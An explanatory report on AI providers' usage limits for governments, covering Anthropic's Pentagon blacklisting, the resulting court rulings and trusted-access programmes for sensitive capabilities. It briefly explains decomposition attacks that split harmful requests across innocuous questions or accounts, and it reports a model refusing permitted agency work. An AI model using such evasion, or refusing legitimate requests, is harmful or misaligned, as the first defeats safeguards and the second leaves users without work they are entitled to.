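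The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also permits many "high-risk" uses, including some in policing, subject to conditions such as human oversight. Most of those conditions were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the existing bans in force.

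The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, whatever type of organisation is involved, so the Act does not cover a private contractor working only on defence, but it does cover soldiers helping police to identify demonstrators. In the satellite example, the Act would cover an army's flood-relief maps without banning them, and would not cover its targeting.

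A provider's terms may therefore be the only AI-specific restriction on how a European army or intelligence agency uses a model, although other national and international law still applies.

### How precise "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" can be

The effect of a use prohibition depends on its wording. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the reference to human rights in Google's new principles "almost meaningless". Critics make a similar complaint about "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon", the two terms at the centre of Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon.

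Suppose a police force uses the satellite tool to follow every car in a city for a week. Most people would call that mass surveillance. OpenAI's definition of domestic mass surveillance includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. If a court had authorised the programme and set a time limit, the police could argue that it was neither. They would still break OpenAI's rules if they used the results to punish people for attending a lawful protest.

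There is a larger gap where surveillance is legal. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the illegal activities it prohibits. Anthropic argues that some of it is legal because the law has not kept up with AI, citing US agencies' purchases of records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed this example in March 2026 by amending their contract to rule out domestic surveillance using commercially acquired personal data. This explicit ban is much harder to argue around than a general promise to obey the law.

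Human control over autonomous weapons is a matter of degree. OpenAI does not support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate" human authorisation, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Someone must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. A drone that hunts tanks for two hours inside a ten-kilometre square might be allowed, although many opponents of autonomous weapons would object. The limits on time and area are at least specific enough for an inspector to check.

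Supporters of use prohibitions reply that laws also use vague words like "reasonable", and that customers must still follow a rule where it clearly applies, even if other cases are unclear. Providers can also clarify their rules with examples. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists examples of prohibited uses, such as tracking people's online activities or movements without notification or consent. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up like case law. But it has promised to share these precedents only within the company, subject to legal and security limits, so customers may see little more than the resulting changes to the principles.

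Anthropic's general policy bans targeting software altogether, so it doesn't have to define an autonomous weapon. A provider needs hard-to-define terms like this mainly when it wants to allow a government some surveillance or weapons work and forbid the rest.

### Relaxing a rule one exception at a time

A provider can also weaken a use prohibition gradually. OpenAI first allowed military customers to do work unrelated to weapons, and later agreed to consider targeting. Anthropic first permitted a short list of intelligence work, and later adopted a general power to adjust its rules by contract. Each step had a plausible reason, and the provider could take it without closing any accounts or announcing a new kind of customer.

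A contract that relies on outside rules to limit use may weaken when those rules change, even if the contract itself doesn't, unless it specifies the version in force at signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that the laws on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the other rules at any time.

Exclusions can disappear just as quickly. OpenAI removed its near-total military ban in one edit. Use prohibitions can also become stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review of automated "high-stakes decisions". The 2026 version extends this requirement to actions, including transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights or safety.

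Human Rights Watch's answer is to put the limits in law, which makes quiet changes harder because a legislature has to debate an amendment in public. But a law that left out defence and national security, as the EU's does, would have little effect on the customers at issue here. Their exceptions are in individual contracts. Readers can learn from Anthropic's published policy that such contracts are possible, but not which governments have them or what they allow.

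## The case for allowing a government any lawful use

Supporters of an any-lawful-use term want the law to be the only limit on what a government does with an AI model. Legislators write the law, judges interpret it, and voters can remove the people who carry it out. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions gives its executives, whom voters cannot remove, a say over public policy.

US defence secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument against Anthropic in February 2026, accusing the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Donald Trump accused it of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Judge Rita Lin quoted both statements in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two conflicting rulings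 on the dispute.

Armed forces also need tools they can depend on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier of a critical tool creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business.

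Suppose an army buys an AI tool for analyzing satellite images from a company in its own country, and the company has trained the model to refuse targeting work. During a flood, an officer asks how many trucks are waiting beside a washed-out road. The model might refuse because the answer could help either a relief convoy or a gun crew. The army may not discover this until it has planned an operation around the tool.

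A similar problem arose at a civilian agency in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a delay in fixing such a problem would matter more in a war.

The charge that Anthropic had a veto overstates what it could do during an operation. Its limits on the Pentagon were contract terms, and it could neither watch the military's use of Claude nor stop it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. No commander would want to wait for that call, but it would only have loosened a restriction already in the contract.

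"Any lawful use" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the government's lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, and the people affected may never learn enough to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Elections and courts therefore give less protection against secret programmes than supporters of "any lawful use" assume. Supporters can reply that Congress should strengthen oversight, and that a software company is a poor substitute for it.

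### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic accepted much of this argument. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company still refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

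Amodei's main argument on weapons was reliability. He told Michael that Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess the Pentagon's operations. A maker is well placed to give this warning, but a better model could remove the objection. The Pentagon also tests each Claude model before using it, and could argue that the buyer should judge the results, as an air force judges whether a missile is accurate enough.

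Anthropic's argument that surveillance law lags behind AI would apply even if Claude made no mistakes. An agency that buys the phone location records of a million people might once have needed thousands of analysts to work out where each person slept, worked and worshipped. A model could do this cheaply. Such purchases may have remained legal partly because nobody could make much use of the data. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

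This is a good objection to treating current law as the only limit. People who would allow any lawful use can answer that Congress should close the gap, because a company that closes it makes policy without a vote. But a ban in Anthropic's contract covers only Anthropic's product, and the agency can still use another tool. That makes the ban less like legislation and also less useful to the people under surveillance.

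Anthropic also claimed that, like any seller, it was free to set its terms. It said that dropping the two limits would contradict the company's founding purpose, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, defended the refusal and rejected the charge that it was anti-democratic. The Washington Examiner opinion article *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* criticised Anthropic's public campaign but held that the company could refuse to sell and the Pentagon could quietly find another vendor.

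Both sides' principles allowed for that outcome. The court cases arose because the government went further.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklisting

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company already had a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting while its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were in force.

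The Pentagon and Anthropic began to disagree that autumn over a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

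Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

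Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and forbade every company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hours later, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract on the evening of 27 February, according to *AI #158*.

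On 2 March Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's public order. The government later conceded that no statute authorised him to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. For one of the designations, the Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts. They could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

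Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by lawful means. The challenge to the other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on 8 April to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing military AI purchases during a war.

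For the next five months one designation was in force and the other was blocked.

### Two laws and two definitions of risk

On 27 August Lin set aside the designation she had blocked in March. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two designations rest on laws that are worded differently, as the table shows.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
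|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
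| Ruling | Lin: Anthropic does not fit the definition | D.C. Circuit: the Pentagon could find that it does |

Section 3252 required Lin to decide whether Anthropic might act as an adversary and subvert a military system. She ruled that the law covers covert acts such as hacking, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier does not become a potential enemy by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. The government had also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

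Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The law requires the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures, but Hegseth had merely declared that none was available. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result.

The 2018 Act applies to "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The main dispute was over "manipulate", which Anthropic argued required bad intent because it comes just after "sabotage" and "maliciously". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control. They read "deny" as declining to allow something. For them the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it",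 as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

On that reading, the maker of the satellite tool could be a supply chain risk because it trained the model to refuse targeting, even though it told the army about the refusal before the sale.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. She argued that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

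Henderson's warning is persuasive, because many software licences restrict what the buyer may do. The 2018 Act does require the head of an agency, before excluding a supplier, to determine in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But judges who defer heavily to the agency on national security may rarely overturn such a finding, so these limits protect suppliers less than a requirement of bad intent would.

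### The fear of the next version

Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down or change it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that an installed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained version. In front of Lin, the government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic could plant a fault in a future version.

The fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude also persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The opinion describes how Anthropic builds limits into the model, including by training it to follow written principles that the company calls a constitution. Anthropic admitted that it encodes restrictions to prevent some tasks, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. Anthropic can therefore change what Claude will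 refuse with each new version.

The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. Lin described what appears to be the same episode as one comment by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Anthropic took no steps to stop the work, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

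Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called overly constrained models shutting down during operations a "deeply sobering prospect". Lin put more weight on testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model on realistic military requests, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government gave her no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault.

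Testing should catch a refusal that appears in the situations the testers rehearse, but it could miss one that appears only in a situation nobody foresaw, whether or not the maker intended the refusal. Every supplier's models carry that risk. Removing Anthropic's two contract terms would not by itself remove anything the company had trained into Claude.

### Speech and notice

The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the definitions of risk do not explain that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential and did not punish the company for supporting AI regulation. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive and that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way without that criticism. She cited Michael's complaint about the company's "increasingly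 hostile manner through the press" and Hegseth's post about its "arrogance".

The courts differed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both of which went far beyond ending a purchase and used openly hostile language. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, and its majority deferred more to the Pentagon on security. But both courts considered events from the same weeks and many of the same statements. Lin's account of the motive is more persuasive on the chronology, because she found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the quarrel had become public.

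The 2018 Act normally requires an agency to give notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets it delay both for an urgent security reason. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Lin applied constitutional due process to the other designation and ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, because the government had shown no urgency.

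On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different threat.

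The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the designation under the 2018 Act stands. Lawyers at Blank Rome have suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go further than the designation requires.

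### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI's lawful-use contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit adds little to the existing rules. No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the main Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

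The clause gives OpenAI a contractual remedy if the Pentagon breaks its own rules. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the contract. If a court agreed, that protection would be the clause's most useful addition to existing law.

The surveillance limit goes further, because its March 2026 ban on using purchased personal data covers work that existing law largely allows. But it applies only to "intentional" surveillance, which leaves out information about Americans that an agency collects while targeting someone else. The clause also begins by referring to applicable law, so the Pentagon might argue that it bans only what was already illegal, though that argument would be hard to defend for purchased data.

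Google and xAI also accepted lawful-use terms for classified work in 2026, according to press reports. Google's contract reportedly says its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Saying that a product is not intended for a use is weaker than having the customer promise not to use it that way, so a customer that did so could more easily argue that it had not broken the contract.

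The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's surveillance clause, which is hard to reconcile with its position that any restriction beyond the law gives a supplier an unacceptable veto. Its agreement suggests that the wording, and perhaps the supplier's manner, mattered as well as the principle. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a larger demand, since it would have forbidden work that both the law and Pentagon policy allow.

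Officials and legislators have proposed rules that would cover all suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed a standard clause giving agencies the right to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The same month Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing and for surveillance of Americans. Her bill should appeal to people who think only the law should limit government use, since it would put restrictions like Anthropic's to a vote.

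### When the customer excludes the supplier

Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer but prohibit two uses. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic regardless of use. Under the designation that still stands, a contractor may not build Claude into a Pentagon information system even to summarise repair manuals, a use neither side ever objected to.

Most customers who dislike a provider's usage policy can only accept it or shop elsewhere. The Pentagon can also order its own suppliers to stop using the product. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A provider negotiating limits on use with a government therefore has to consider the rest of its business as well as the contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may now be more careful about airing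 disputes with the Pentagon.

The prohibition did achieve something, since Anthropic never agreed to the two uses. But it no longer affects how the Pentagon uses AI in those areas, because the Pentagon can use models from companies with looser terms.

The government's need for a good product also limits how far it will go against a supplier. In April 2026, while one designation was in force, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

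## The case for opening sensitive uses only to verified customers

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to a small group of organisations it had chosen, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. People who hold the fourth position want providers to handle sensitive capabilities in roughly this way, through trusted access. Honest customers would then have a way to qualify, which an exclusion does not give them, and the provider would learn more about who is asking than it does under a use prohibition.

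The idea predates the current programmes. *Structured access* (2022) gave the example of a developer that does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and refuse anyone who wanted the model for diagnosis.

### Why the wording of a request cannot settle it

A provider that answers Wybitul's question about viral surface proteins may help an attacker, but refusing would fail the vaccine researcher. Asking users why they want to know doesn't help much, since anyone can claim to work at a vaccine laboratory.

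An attacker can also avoid asking anything that looks harmful. Safety systems would refuse a request to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system. But in a decomposition attack, the attacker breaks the request into ordinary questions, each of which a student might ask, and assembles the answers. A provider that compares many requests from one account may notice the pattern, but the attacker can spread them over several accounts, which is harder to do when the provider checks identities.

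### Wybitul's scheme, step by step

Wybitul proposes that providers refuse these ambiguous questions by default and let users unlock answers with credentials. The provider would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, with help from experts in each field. The categories have to be narrow. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for instance, requires knowing how to obtain, culture and purify it, and how to run specialised equipment. Experts would rate each kind of knowledge separately by how often it is used for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent, because its schedules list the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

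The provider would then set the credential required for each category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The identity check leaves a record that investigators can follow after an incident, which may deter some people, but it doesn't assess whether a customer is trustworthy.

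When a user asks a question, the provider classifies the model's answer and compares its category with the user's credentials. If the classifier is confident that the answer belongs to a restricted category, the provider refuses and tells the user which credential would unlock it. If the classifier is unsure, the provider might let the model write the answer but keep fuller records and review the answer before the user sees it. The provider could also tighten the limits on users who keep breaking them.

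Wybitul estimates that the extra friction would be small. Even requiring verification for every question about pathogens, a much cruder rule than the one proposed, would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

The 0.85% comes from a keyword search of the topic labels on one million anonymised conversations with Claude. The keywords included fragments as broad as "neuro", so the search probably caught many conversations unrelated to pathogens. But the data covered only Claude's free and Pro plans, which left out laboratories using the API. As an average, the figure also doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall. A virologist might face the check every day, though most users never would.

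Wybitul estimates that a one-off identity check would cost under $2 per user, although the service cited as an example charges at least $2. The estimate does not cover biosafety certificates, which are much harder to get than an identity check. Both figures indicate only what the scheme might cost. Wybitul did not build or test it, and so did not measure how many attackers it would stop.

### A policy on uses and a policy on users

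Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an access review with two parts. A use case policy defines which purposes justify access to a dual-use capability, and a user policy defines how the provider establishes a customer's identity and trustworthiness. The review considers purpose as well as the customer because a certified security tester can still attack a bank that hasn't hired her.

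Under the use case policy, an applicant might submit a statement of intended use, much as academics submit plans for dual-use research to a review body. The provider would then check over time whether the customer's queries match the statement. The paper borrows several warning signs from banking, including connections from sanctioned countries, a sudden jump in activity and a change in who owns the account.

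When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, so the authorities made the splitting itself a crime. DeepMind's paper suggests that AI providers could likewise penalise attempts to evade monitoring. This would give a provider grounds to act against a decomposition attack even if no single question broke a rule.

To apply the user policy, a provider could ask for government identification, check lists of known terrorists, search news reports and look at the customer's past queries. Banks check riskier customers more closely and may demand a full list of a company's owners.

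The closest precedent in biology comes from companies that make DNA to order. US guidance recommends that they compare each order with databases of known pathogens, as a check on its likely use, and also verify that the buyer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

The two policies would treat a foreign army's use of the satellite tool for flood relief differently from its use for targeting. The army would have to prove its identity and state that it wanted to map flooded roads. If it later sent images of artillery positions, the provider could withdraw access because the work no longer matched its stated purpose.

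### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a way for firms to prepare their defences with an unreleased model. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Glasswing started with about 50 participants and added 150 more in June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

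For later rounds, Anthropic planned to prioritize operators of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. The trade publication IDM reported that each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total had been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners.

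These numbers are good evidence that vetted customers used the model legitimately, but weaker evidence that the world became safer, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider security effort in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

In June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Glasswing partners received it as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and the public received it as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. These refusals affect unverified customers, especially programmers whose everyday work resembles an attack.

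### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, but did not include Mythos. On 6 October the company combined it with Glasswing in an expanded programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
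|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams that attack systems with permission | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, and writing attack tools and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
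| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, individuals must have government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants also describe their security work.

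Applicants for the Red Team tier must provide more evidence. A testing firm can show an accreditation, full membership of an international incident-response forum or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. An in-house team must prove its own skill and show that its employer has a security programme. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access, whom Anthropic vets together with the US government, must also explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing.

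Approved customers must still follow the usage policy. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps its biology safeguards in every tier. An approved security team at a hospital therefore gets no extra help with virology, which fits Wybitul's idea of a separate credential for each subject.

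Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Refused applicants can still use the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days.

The programme still excludes some customers by category. In October, several of the grounds for refusal on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page had little to do with an applicant's honesty. Anthropic considered whether someone could compel the organisation to give up its access, and was more cautious about firms that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. A testing firm that worked for a police force might therefore have been refused when an otherwise identical firm that worked for a bank would have been accepted. Anthropic left this list out of a later version of the page.

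### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who supplied more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now runs trusted access through Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme. In August it split Daybreak into two levels, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

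Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Red adds simulated attacks and the tools for carrying them out. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, would go first to a small group of approved Red customers and to the rest within weeks. Google's similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

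OpenAI reviews applications by considering the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. These criteria combine a user policy with a use case policy, as DeepMind's paper recommends. Unlike the others, the last factor favours applicants whose work will help many other people.

Individual members must pass a government ID check and log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to meet its security requirements. Anyone who misses the deadline goes back to standard access but can still use ChatGPT.

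OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect its customer checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its existing cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set for it. This training could stop the model from entering another company's network during a test, but it would do less against a user who lied about the scope.

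### Standing and intention

The most basic objection to trusted access is that credentials show a person's standing, not their intentions. A certificate in penetration testing, for example, proves that its holder knows how to break into computers. Supporters can reply that a check is still useful if it admits a much larger share of honest applicants than of dishonest ones.

Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits and ten of them are criminals. Suppose also that 80% of the honest people and one of the criminals can pass a verification check. If a provider that had refused everyone introduced the check, 7,992 honest people and one criminal would gain access. If the provider had previously answered everyone, nine criminals and 1,998 honest people would lose access.

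Wybitul argues that verification is a clear improvement when a provider offers it only for requests it already refuses. On this view, legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing, and safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. The argument is right about users, but the effect on safety depends on how much damage a single criminal who passes the checks could do with a model that has fewer safeguards than the public version.

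A verified customer who misused a model could do a lot of damage. According to Shao, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. A provider therefore needs to keep checking what even its most trusted customers do after verifying them.

Outsiders can't yet replace the invented numbers in this example with real ones. Anthropic's help page gives target review times, but not how many people apply, how many the company refuses or how many lose access for misuse.

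### Stolen and lent accounts

A criminal who cannot pass the checks might steal the account of someone who can. Anthropic requires Defense customers to use multi-factor authentication and to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team customers must already have these logins, as well as company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. The main weakness is that organisations attest to these controls themselves.

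Lending access is harder to prevent, because the verified person cooperates. An approved tester could ask a question for a friend and email the answer, and no login rule would stop it. The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people in an organisation could do this. Anthropic also prohibits members from serving clients without separate approval for each service. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff use the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients give the model their own instructions.

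Monitoring can help detect customers who lend their access to others when the lending changes the pattern of use. DeepMind's paper suggests watching for abrupt changes in activity, which might reveal that a small testing firm had begun to resell its access. Monitoring would probably miss a customer who lends access only as an occasional favour.

Keeping records for this purpose reduces honest members' privacy. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default but exempts some organisations. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and auditing methods that protect users' privacy.

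### Teams without the right papers

Some honest applicants will fail because they lack documents. Anthropic's list of accepted accreditations for testing firms includes the British CHECK and one from the American FedRAMP. A firm with none of the listed accreditations can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can show recent work. A two-person firm in Nairobi could meet these conditions, but only if both people had paid for a certificate. Individuals cannot get Red Team Access.

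Choosing which customers get access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to an equally skilled rival that got access in April.

Both companies have tried to help smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic offers $35 million in credits for open-source security and regular free scans for open-source projects. Credits can help a team that cannot afford the model, but the team still needs the evidence to qualify for access.

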